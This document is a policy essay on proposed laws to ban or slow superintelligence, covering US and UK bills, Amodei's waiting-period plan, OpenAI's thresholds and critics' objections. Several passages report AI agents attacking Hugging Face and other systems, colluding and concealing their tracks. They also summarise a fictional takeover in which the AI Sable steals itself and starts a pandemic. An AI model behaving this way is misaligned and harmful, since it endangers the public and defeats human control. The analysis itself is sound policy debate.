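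Even with a clearer definition, the main difficulty is that a researcher has to decide whether to begin a training run before anyone can test the resulting model. Engineers can predict fairly well how a model's average error will fall as they add compute, but they are much worse at predicting when a particular ability will appear. Sanders told reporters that it was "fairly insane" that the industry does not know where AI may go next. This uncertainty is a strong argument for supervising the work but a weak one for imprisoning somebody because of how an experiment turned out.

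The sponsors compare their penalties with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The comparison fails because there is no agreed way to measure superintelligence and no known amount of training that produces it. Someone enriching uranium, by contrast, can measure the enrichment at each stage and knows what weapons-grade material is.

Courts might soften the law by requiring proof of knowledge. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), a case about a rifle altered to fire automatically, the Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove the owner knew it could do so. If judges read the AI bill the same way, a researcher whose model turned out unexpectedly capable would not be guilty of building it, but could become guilty by keeping it running after tests had shown what it could do. The penalties also cover attempts, and a person normally has to intend a crime to be guilty of attempting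 it. If a company had told investors it was trying to build superintelligence, those statements would help prosecutors prove intent.

The Department of AI would probably be the first to decide whether a system was superintelligent, perhaps with a standard set of tests. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* points out that regulators would have to determine when improvements across a broad enough range of abilities become unacceptable. In a criminal trial, though, a judge would interpret the statute and would not have to accept the department's reading. A jury would then have to find beyond reasonable doubt that the model met the definition, and respected scientists could testify on both sides.

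Congress could avoid most of this by making it a crime to break a procedure, such as by training a system with more than 10^25 operations without an approved plan or by ignoring an order to stop. A researcher can check both before starting work. The bill's development plans already provide a basis for such a rule, provided the law also protects anyone who honestly follows an approved plan. However, a developer who trained a dangerous system just below the limit could not be punished until the department noticed it and issued an order.

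Forced dissolution raises a separate problem because it punishes people who had nothing to do with the offence. Dissolving Google would close a search engine and an email service that billions of people use. Prosecutors became more reluctant to charge large firms after the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed following its indictment in 2002 and about 28,000 Americans lost their jobs there. A government might well hesitate to dissolve the few companies most likely to commit the crime.

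### Sobel's bill and the British government's reply

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the House of Commons on 8 September. ControlAI, a campaign group that wants superintelligence banned worldwide, wrote the bill with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The bill would ban developing, deploying or operating superintelligence in Britain and commit the country to working for an international ban.

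The British bill defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities in their work. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes the definition in full. The definition directly addresses the loss of control that the bill's supporters fear. It makes no comparison with human intelligence, so nobody would have to count domains or choose a typical human to apply it.

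This makes the definition broader in one respect, because the system need not be generally intelligent. A program that could only break into computers might qualify if it could stop the police or the health service from working. Sanders said in his December speech that an OpenAI agent had hacked into Australia's healthcare system, according to Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*. If a similar attack happened in Britain, the model behind it might already count as superintelligent under the bill, even if it was plainly worse than people at many other things. That would depend largely on how serious the damage had to be. An earlier proposal that Sobel supported, which ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* reproduces, set a higher bar, requiring that a system could compromise national security by itself, escape human oversight and "upend international stability".

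British researchers would have the same timing problem, since they too could test a model only after training it. A British court cannot strike down an Act of Parliament for vagueness, but it can declare that the Act conflicts with the European Convention on Human Rights, which requires that people be able to work out, with legal advice if necessary, what conduct is criminal. The British bill's rules on "precursors" look more workable. In the Sanders-Casar bill the word refers to dangerous abilities, but here it means the resources and inputs that someone could use to build a superintelligence. Ministers could monitor and restrict these before anyone began an experiment, and a rule about a particular kind of chip is easy to understand.

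On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill and to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek an international agreement. According to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026), the signatories came from all the main parties and included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. Sobel argues that the danger belongs with other threats to national security, and that delaying international talks makes people more likely to lose control of AI.

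The British government replied that the bill was not the right approach and that it was "exploring" narrower action on risks to national security, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* on the day Sobel introduced the bill. Ministers also rejected a proposed "kill switch", a power to turn off an AI model in an emergency. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* argues that such a switch could work only if countries agreed when and how to use it. The bill would arguably also need agreement from other countries to work. A British ban would have some direct effect because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but the American companies could carry on at home.

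The bill had little chance without the government's support. Sobel introduced it under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbench MP make a short speech for a new law but does not guarantee time to debate it. The Commons scheduled the next stage for Friday 13 November. Bills like this usually wait behind others on a Friday, and if time runs out, a single MP can block the bill by objecting. MPs mostly use such bills to draw attention to a problem and put pressure on ministers.

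### Supporters, opponents and the plan for 2027

The American bill has some support inside the companies it would restrict. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and "we shouldn't be playing such games", according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking only for himself, said the most likely result of the present course was an "existential catastrophe".

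Others who worry about superintelligence have held back from fully supporting the sponsors' approach. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Andrea Miotti of ControlAI agrees with the ban but has been showing congressional offices of both parties his own draft. As he explains in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, his draft would forbid superintelligence while letting other AI development continue for defence and economic competition. That might attract Republicans who would never vote for a general pause. But the definition of superintelligence would matter far more than it would under a pause, because companies could keep developing AI right up to the legal limit.

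The most common objection is that China would continue its own research. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. Sanders answers that Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev, Boston 25 News reported. The treaty they signed in 1987 eliminated a whole class of missiles, but it bound both countries at the same time, whereas the bill would have the United States stop first and negotiate afterwards. Sanders could reply that a country is more convincing when it asks others to stop if it has already stopped itself. But stopping first could also weaken the American position, because Beijing would have less reason to offer anything in return for a pause that Congress had already imposed.

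On 2 December Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a speech to the Senate. He listed recent disruptions to air travel, banking and email, and a reported rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks, and said they could be the start of "catastrophic breakdowns" in critical infrastructure, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026). He pointed out that a health department would shut a restaurant whose food made customers sick. The comparison suits the systems that have already broken into other companies' computers better than it suits the permanent ban, which forbids a product that nobody has yet made. Sanders defended the ban as a precaution, saying that the experts' fears might be misplaced but that he would rather be safe than sorry.

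His bill never had much chance of passing a Congress that Republicans controlled and that could not agree even on much weaker rules. He plans to introduce it again in the session that begins in January. Bills lapse at the end of each two-year Congress, so he can change the definition before he reintroduces it.

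## The case for a legal speed limit

Sanders and Casar cannot enforce their ban without a workable definition of superintelligence. A speed limit reduces that problem because it regulates how quickly a company may move from one model to the next, without setting a final limit on capability. Its supporters accept that AI will become much more capable, and some are building it. They want researchers to have time to understand each new model before it helps build a stronger one, and many want the law to hold every leading company to the same pace.

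### What the extra time would be for

Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because nobody could have used the time well. The models of that year could not act coherently on their own or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He wrote in September that slowing down to study their dangers would have been like doing psychology experiments on bacteria. Today's models show the faults that worry him, so researchers can study them directly. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if companies spent it on alignment.

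He also expects the danger to grow quickly. In September he feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents more capable than the one that attacked Hugging Face, and no better behaved, could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is his personal forecast.

Amodei gives three reasons for not stopping altogether. Authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the world would lose great benefits in medicine and elsewhere, and he thinks people can build the technology safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

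In September, Amodei wanted companies to set standards together while lawmakers worked on legislation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. But competitors who agree to delay their products may break antitrust law, and Amodei acknowledged that some useful kinds of coordination would need the government's support. Voluntary restraint also puts a careful company at a disadvantage. Google released its fourth Gemini 4 model since mid-October while Anthropic was holding back its next training run, as Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) noted. By 30 November, Amodei was asking for binding rules, arguing that a single company that ignored them could endanger the public.

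### Five principles for a law

Amodei's outline would bind only frontier companies. Its first principle would require them to assess risks when they begin training a model and when they begin using it internally, and to disclose serious incidents publicly. According to Diario TI, the second would have government agencies, or testers they license, examine models for dangers involving biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, the government could block its release, its training or its use inside the company. It would have to follow a defined administrative process, to guard against arbitrary decisions. The third principle would place independent evaluators inside every frontier company.

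All three depend on outsiders being able to see what a company is doing, and early experience is mixed. Anthropic withheld much of the evidence behind METR's recent findings for commercial reasons, according to Diario TI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly because they have trade secrets to protect. A legal duty would at least let an agency insist on access.

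The fourth principle is the speed limit, a waiting period before a new model may help to build its successor. The fifth would stop companies from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. A qualified agency such as CAISSI, a US government body that tests AI, would set the thresholds. Amodei prefers capability thresholds to a limit on computing power, but he does not propose specific ones.

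Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would rather cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) argues that the science of risk assessment is so immature that officials would have to make contested judgements about which models to block. Lifland still wants the government to have the power to block models, because he trusts companies even less to weigh public risks against their own profits.

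### How a waiting period slows research

AI already helps with AI research in many ordinary ways, such as writing code to filter data, and Amodei doesn't object to that. He thinks no company should attempt the other extreme, full recursive self-improvement. A waiting period uses time to draw the line between the two, so officials don't have to decide which research tasks an AI may perform. Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from getting out of control.

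Suppose, purely as a hypothetical, that a company needs 60 days of research with its newest model to produce the next one, and has to wait W days before starting each round. It can then complete 365 ÷ (60 + W) rounds a year. With no wait that comes to about 6.1. Anthropic's own rule of 14 days reduces it to 4.9, and the 90 days at the top of Amodei's proposed range reduce it to 2.4. The effect grows if AI makes the research itself faster:

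| Length of research (hypothetical) | Rounds a year with no wait | With 14 days | With 60 days | With 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 6.1 | 4.9 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 10 days | 36.5 | 15.2 | 5.2 | 3.7 |

A 90-day wait would allow only about four rounds a year, and a 14-day wait up to 26, however fast the research became. The best argument for a fixed wait is that it would slow a company fairly little while people still do most of the work, but a great deal if AI starts to replace them.

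The arithmetic exaggerates the delay, because researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited. Lifland built a fuller model of AI progress and got smaller effects, though his figures are the middle values of very wide ranges. He estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. If Anthropic's 14-day rule stayed in place throughout, the delays would be about two weeks and four weeks respectively. He estimates that postponing one training run by six weeks while other research continues, as Anthropic has done, gains only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

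In his figures for the longer wait, he also assumes that it covers every small improvement. Amodei's version would apply only to a model with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid the wait by making ten modest improvements in a row. Lawmakers could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed the full wait, so that small improvements add up.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic may lengthen its own wait over time. But Anthropic has a reason to keep the wait short as long as its competitors have no wait.

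### The staff letter and OpenAI's proposal

Employees of frontier AI companies had raised the idea before Amodei did. In late July more than 1,000 of them signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*). Signatories did not have to favour any particular limit. Lifland and colleagues use "pacing" to mean controlling when AI above a specified level appears in one country or worldwide.

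OpenAI's proposal concerns how far AI should go as well as how fast. Altman and Brockman published the plan a few hours after Amodei's second essay. Its limits on superintelligence would rise as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. They argue that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if they could no longer understand it, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold would depend mainly on whether people can still monitor what the models are doing.

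To measure progress, OpenAI suggests perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens in the text and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th token based on the tokens before it. A model that gives every correct token a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8. If that chance improves to one in four, perplexity falls to 4.

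Perplexity is easy to calculate but poorly suited to a legal limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that it is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. OpenAI also calculates its figures on its own internal code, which outsiders cannot check. Nor does perplexity show how far a model is ahead of people, because even small language models were better than humans at predicting the next word long before anyone thought them generally smarter.

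The larger weakness is that the plan relies on agreement between companies. Altman and Brockman don't specify a first limit, who would verify compliance or what the penalty would be for breaking the rules. They point out that a company slowing down alone cannot tell whether its rivals are doing the same. That is a good argument for a common rule, but under a voluntary standard without inspection, companies still wouldn't know whether their rivals were complying.

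### What existing laws reach

The European Union already has binding rules for the most capable models. Under the AI Act, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed, or will pass, 10^25 operations. It must also evaluate the model, protect it against theft, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand access to a model and ask the provider to restrict or withdraw it. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

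Some of this work has to begin before release, but the Act generally exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. The Commission's strongest powers concern access to that market. A company in California that used a new model only to design the next one would mostly fall outside them, and the Act would not require it to wait.

The American state laws go less far. In June, Amodei described New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as transparency legislation and asked for stronger rules modelled on those for aircraft. The New York law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. Such duties can reveal something about research inside a company, but they do not limit how fast that research proceeds. A developer could publish an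 accurate account of its methods and immediately put a new model to work on its successor.

Amodei's second, fourth and fifth principles would therefore let public authorities delay or block work that never leaves the laboratory, a power none of these laws gives them.

### Whether the leading companies would write the rules

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, expects AI regulation to lead to regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the agency that is supposed to supervise it. He argues that frontier companies can afford large legal teams and would write rules that keep new competitors out, Freedom Bunker reports. He also complains that Amodei discusses at length how to control AI but not how to control the officials who could shut it down.

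Amodei answers the first charge by saying that smaller companies would be exempt. The exemption would protect a start-up until it became good enough to compete, which is when Le Pogam's objection begins to matter. The cost of evaluators and audits would probably be small for a company already spending billions on training. A waiting period could even help challengers if Congress applied it only to models better than any competitor's, because the leader would have to wait while others caught up. If it applied whenever a company improved on its own last model, everyone would wait and the leader would find it easier to stay ahead.

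Anthropic's commercial position gives critics another reason for suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, which it has since done. Karpf objects to the industry policing itself. That objection supports a law over OpenAI's agreement between companies, but not if Anthropic drafts the law.

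Anthropic's lobbying is better evidence than its motives. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, opposed overriding state laws unless Congress passed a federal law at least as strong as the company's own proposal. Diario TI, citing TechCrunch, says a draft bill by Anthropic that came to light in October would override state laws. In November, Amodei wrote that any federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. The October draft might fit the June position but is hard to reconcile with the November essay. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI says Anthropic's lobbying aims at minimal oversight, whatever the promises in the essays.

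Amodei says that obeying the new law should not shield a developer from lawsuits over harm caused by its carelessness, which is the opposite of what a company seeking protection would want. If Anthropic later backed a bill without that provision, its critics would have a much stronger case.

### Whether China would take the lead

A limit on American companies might let Chinese ones overtake them. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China about six to seven months behind. If Chinese companies kept their present pace, Lifland's estimated delay of three and a half to five months would use up at least half of the American lead.

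Chinese companies would probably slow down too, because they depend heavily on following American ones. They train their models on the outputs of American models (distillation), copy methods that others have already shown to work and may benefit from stolen secrets. ChinaTalk estimates that without such help China would be 13 to 14 months behind. It concludes that limiting American companies' computing power, or their use of AI in research, would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. Holding back finished models for longer might leave the lead unchanged or even widen it, since Chinese companies would have less to learn from.

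Amodei's waiting period is weaker than a release delay in this respect. It would stop Anthropic from using a new model to improve the next one, but not from selling access to the new model. A Chinese company could start learning from the model while Anthropic was still waiting. Congress could close this gap by delaying release too, or by requiring companies to do more to prevent distillation. Amodei would also tighten controls on chip exports and on China's remote use of data centres. These measures might preserve the lead, but they make Chinese cooperation less likely. The state newspaper Global Times called his September plan an attempt to hold back China through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

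### Whether a slower route ends in the same place

Casar responded to the November essay by calling again for a ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control", as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reported. Supporters of a ban think that under a speed limit, companies would still build the same uncontrollable system, a little later. If Yudkowsky is right that making it safe could take thirty years, a delay of a few months would barely help.

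Lifland welcomes the waiting period but shares much of this worry. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China. He would therefore pause American AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume development only if that failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as the United States could without losing.

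Amodei could reply that he proposes more than a fixed delay. The agency could lengthen the waiting period substantially, and the fifth principle would block models above a threshold until safety caught up. A strict agency could use these powers to hold up frontier research for years, which would amount to a pause, but a lenient one could let every model through after 60 days.

Much therefore depends on what happens when the evidence is unclear. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei does not explain why he thinks people can build AI safely, or how he would find out if he were wrong. An agency would face the same question with each new model. Amodei would let the government block a model that poses an unacceptable risk, which seems to require officials to prove the danger. OpenAI would set a stricter test by making the developer demonstrate its safeguards first, but its plan gives nobody the power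 to refuse permission.

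## The case against legal restraint

Supporters of a ban and supporters of a speed limit both think frontier research is dangerous enough for the state to slow it. Some opponents deny this. Others accept that the danger may be real but expect legal limits to cost too much, give governments too much power or let China take the lead.

### Whether the extinction argument is proven

Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, thinks AI is about as likely to wipe out humanity as visiting aliens are. He can't rule it out, but he sees no reason to worry. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, a conversation with Yascha Mounk after the attack on Hugging Face, he called extinction by AI a "made-up risk" that people take seriously because of films and science fiction.

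A prediction that first appeared in fiction can still be right, so the reasoning behind it matters more than its origin. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) examines that reasoning in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI. The book claims that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone on Earth will die. Kraus thinks that claim depends on three things nobody knows.

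One point of dispute is how hard alignment would be. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI to evolution, which favoured people who survived and had children but left them craving ice cream. Kraus objects that no engineer was supervising evolution, whereas a company can stop training, test a model and change it. Existing AI might also help with alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI able to solve the problem would already be too dangerous to trust, and that people could not tell a correct solution from a wrong one. Kraus finds it hard to rule out a model clever enough to help and safe enough to use.

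It is also uncertain whether a hostile AI would win. In the book's fictional example, a system called Sable steals a copy of itself, gets into biological laboratories and starts a pandemic. Kraus points out that people could make each step harder, for example by improving security or using other models to watch for signs of malice. Other AI systems might also resist a takeover, though Yudkowsky and Soares expect them to collude.

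The last uncertainty is what will happen before anyone builds a superintelligence. In the fictional scenario in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, nobody properly tests an AI called Sable, and intelligence agencies blame its cyberattacks on human hackers. Kraus finds this implausible and expects visible accidents before then to push governments into acting. The book also assumes a sharp break between AI that is weak enough to study safely and AI that can kill everyone. If capability rises gradually instead, each generation of models could help make the next one safe.

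The incidents of 2026 gave each side some support. The public learned of the Hugging Face attack while AI agents were still bad at covering their tracks, and reacted strongly, much as Kraus expected. But hundreds of agents took part, and OpenAI had not used known precautions that would have prevented the attack, according to *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (2026), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. This makes the collusion and the careless company in Sable's story easier to believe.

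Kraus does not conclude that governments should leave AI alone, because even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high. Narayanan and Kapoor go further and reject this reasoning. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that figures such as a 10% chance of extinction have no sound basis. Car insurers can estimate risk from past accidents, but there is no such record for superintelligence. They compare the danger to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was always going to either hit or miss, and further measurements settled which. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to fund research that would reduce the uncertainty about AI in the same way.

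That is good advice as long as the research is safe. Astronomers can study an asteroid from a distance, but if Yudkowsky is right, the only conclusive test of a superintelligence would require building one. Someone who doubts the probabilities still has to decide whether to allow that experiment.

### Treating AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor think a technology can be "normal" and still important. They compare AI to electricity, which transformed the economy over decades as businesses learned to use it. Narayanan told Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, that many bottlenecks lie between a new capability and its effects on the world, good or bad.

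"AI as Normal Technology", by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that "nonproliferation" policies might help against a superintelligence but would make the world less safe if AI is normal technology. These policies limit who can obtain powerful AI, for example by requiring licences to build it or banning open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. With fewer developers, more products would depend on the same model, and one flaw could affect them all, just as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Only researchers at a few companies would have the access they need to study the best models. And if someone stole a model or found a much cheaper way to train one, the restrictions would fail and no other defences would be ready.

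Narayanan and Kapoor propose resilience instead, which means strengthening society's ability to prevent, absorb and recover from harm, whoever causes it. In their May 2026 essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they suggest, for example, that governments could pay for AI-assisted security tests of hospitals, schools and power grids, and that laboratories that make DNA to order could screen customers' requests. Their model is internet security, where companies patched their software and paid people to report flaws, and governments did not restrict access to computers. They admit that this took time and that teenagers could bring down major websites before defences improved.

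A government could adopt all of these resilience measures and still limit research, so the argument for resilience does not by itself rule out restraint. The two policies conflict mainly over open models. Narayanan and Kapoor want these models widely available so that defenders can use them, but acknowledge that this could make a superintelligence harder to control. Their advice therefore depends partly on how likely a superintelligence is.

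The May essay sets a higher standard of proof for "extraordinary" interventions, meaning those that act on predicted harm, restrict people who are not directly responsible for it, or bypass the normal lawmaking process. The Sanders-Casar bill clearly acts on predicted harm, but it would go through Congress and would restrict the companies whose agents have already attacked other people's computers. By this standard, it is less extraordinary than an emergency order would be.

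In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor expected companies to trust an AI with important decisions only after it had behaved well in less critical settings. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, disputed this, citing the chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update and soon returned to service. The Hugging Face attack is stronger evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because the agents did the damage during the testing that was supposed to reveal such faults.

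In September, Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that they had paid too little attention to accidents during development and testing, had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. They still hold that dangerous behaviour will usually appear before it causes serious harm. But they now call for urgent investment in AI control (safeguards outside the model that limit what it can do) and for companies to be liable for their agents' actions. They also describe standards for how companies are run as "a key way to pace the frontier". This brings them closer to Amodei, though he would also let officials delay or block a model.

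### What delay would cost

A halt could also delay inventions that save lives. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to an earlier article by Miotti, argues that a model that can design a deadly virus might also help design a vaccine against it. It also mentions asteroid strikes, climate change and the collapse of power grids as threats that better AI might reduce.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a more radical version of this argument in a 2026 working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient with a fatal condition, because everyone now alive will otherwise die. The economist Charles Jones had already modelled the trade-off between growth and extinction risk in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). He found that the risk worth taking depends heavily on what people would gain. Those already well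 off might accept little risk to become richer, but much more to live far longer.

A rough calculation shows why the length of a delay matters. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose AI would eventually prevent either a tenth of these deaths or all of them, and that a legal limit postpones this by the full length of the delay. Dividing the extra deaths by the world's 8.3 billion people gives the cut in extinction risk that would save as many lives on average:

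| Delay | Share of deaths AI would prevent | Extra deaths | Cut in extinction risk needed to balance them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 10% | 2 million | 0.024 percentage points |
| 4 months | 100% | 20 million | 0.24 percentage points |
| 30 years | 10% | 180 million | 2.2 percentage points |
| 30 years | 100% | 1.8 billion | 22 percentage points |

Lifland expects Amodei's waiting period to cause a delay of about four months, while Yudkowsky guesses that making superintelligence safe would take thirty years. The calculation ignores people not yet born, whose lives would strengthen the case for delay, and any centuries of extra life, which would weaken it. Even so, the harm done by waiting is a much better objection to a ban lasting decades than to a speed limit.

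The objection also fits poorly with the idea that AI is normal technology. If businesses need decades to make good use of a new invention, they can keep benefiting from existing models while research stops. Mint's *Data-centre slowdown* observes that mainstream businesses are adopting AI slowly and only a few users can make full use of the most capable models. The main exceptions would be fields where researchers can use a better model immediately. In mathematics, for example, OpenAI recently released 722 manuscripts that claim to settle 377 open questions.

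### Who would control the power to stop research

Kapoor and Narayanan fear that if a government can decide which models companies may release, it will come to control what people may research and publish. As training gets cheaper, more people can build a given model, so officials would need wider powers each year to enforce the limit. Whether this would require mass surveillance depends on how enforcement works. New technologies would then give officials reasons to keep those powers. Kapoor and Narayanan challenge supporters to say where they would stop, for example whether they would restrict researchers' movement between countries. MIRI's draft treaty partly confirms their fear, since it would forbid some publications and let officials monitor researchers.

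The historical record on whether such powers last is mixed. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some, but court rulings and executive decisions later undid most of the limits. But Kapoor and Narayanan point out that terrorism with dynamite helped bring about an expansion of FBI surveillance that Americans came to accept.

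Officials might also use their powers selectively. After the June order that cut foreign nationals off from Anthropic's newest models, the podcast host Prakash Narayanan called this kind of unstructured regulation a "small tyranny" that looked almost vengeful. He was talking to Liron Shapira, who wants AI development paused. In *Why I'm Happy the Government BANNED Claude Fable*, Shapira agrees that the government acted clumsily and for bad motives, but welcomes the precedent. Opponents of restraint can cite the same precedent, because a government with the power to pause AI for good reasons could also abuse it. A law with published criteria and a right of appeal would reduce that risk.

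A greater danger is that the state would stop everyone else's research and continue its own, adding a monopoly on the most powerful AI to its monopoly on legitimate force. Yudkowsky's proposal forbids this because it makes no exception for governments or armies. Miotti's draft would let military AI develop up to the limit. In either case, a government could break its own rule in a secret laboratory, and its citizens might never find out. Foreign inspectors would be a better safeguard than a domestic agency that answers to the same president as the laboratory.

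Leaving research alone would not spread power widely either. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supports slowing down enough to get alignment right but warns against leaving oversight to a handful of companies, according to The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate*. Someone who fears concentrated power therefore has to weigh a government's power to stop research against the power companies would have without legal restraint.

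### Whether China would carry on

The Trump administration has increasingly prioritized staying ahead of China over new restrictions. People who take superintelligence seriously can oppose a slowdown for the same reason. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI but still opposes a US slowdown that the country's adversaries would not match. Business Standard's *Pacing the AI frontier* (2026) notes that even Amodei calls China the "toughest dilemma" for his plan.

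Chinese companies are only months behind, so the United States could well lose its lead if it halted frontier AI research for years. But their record of keeping up makes it doubtful that racing would give the United States a lasting advantage. Mint expects rivals to catch up with any leading company within a month or two.

Lord Hunt, in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, answers that the leading countries endanger themselves. Armed forces increasingly rely on AI, and no government benefits from losing control of its weapons. Miotti would combine an American ban with agreements between countries and measures to deter anyone from building superintelligence. Both replies assume that Beijing sees the danger too. If it thought superintelligence could be controlled, it could treat an American halt as a chance to win.

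How much the danger has to grow before racing becomes a mistake depends on what a country thinks it could lose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that China will race whatever the United States does. Building a controllable superintelligence first is worth +1 to the United States, letting China do so is worth −1, and a loss of human control is worth −100. If the United States stops, the chance of losing control is 10%, so stopping is worth

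0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−100) = −10.9.

If both countries race and each is equally likely to win, the +1 and −1 cancel out on average. Racing is then worth −100 × L, where L is the chance of losing control during the race. Racing beats stopping only if L is below 10.9%, so American participation must add less than one percentage point to that chance. For someone who scores a loss of control at only −10, racing is better if American participation adds less than nine points.

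A joint halt that both countries obeyed would leave things as they are, with a payoff of zero, which is better than either option. The rivalry with China is therefore a strong argument against stopping alone, but a much weaker one against an agreement that each side could check.

### The Trump administration and the accord

The Trump administration's AI policy is more cautious than the president's description of AI takeover fears as a "hoax" suggests. Soon after taking office in 2025, Trump told officials to end his predecessor's rules on advanced AI, but Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees a change of direction in two directives of June 2026. One of them, the order on voluntary testing, gives the government up to a month to check a model for national security risks. Newsday (2026) reported that Trump had postponed a signing ceremony less than two weeks earlier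 because he feared a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead. According to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, the government kept its rulebook for frontier models private after a White House meeting with the leading companies in August, and this annoyed smaller laboratories.

The administration is more willing to regulate how people use AI. In March, in the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it asked Congress to require services to reduce the risks of sexual exploitation and self-harm if minors are likely to use them. The framework would create no new regulator and would override state AI laws, according to an automated summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026).

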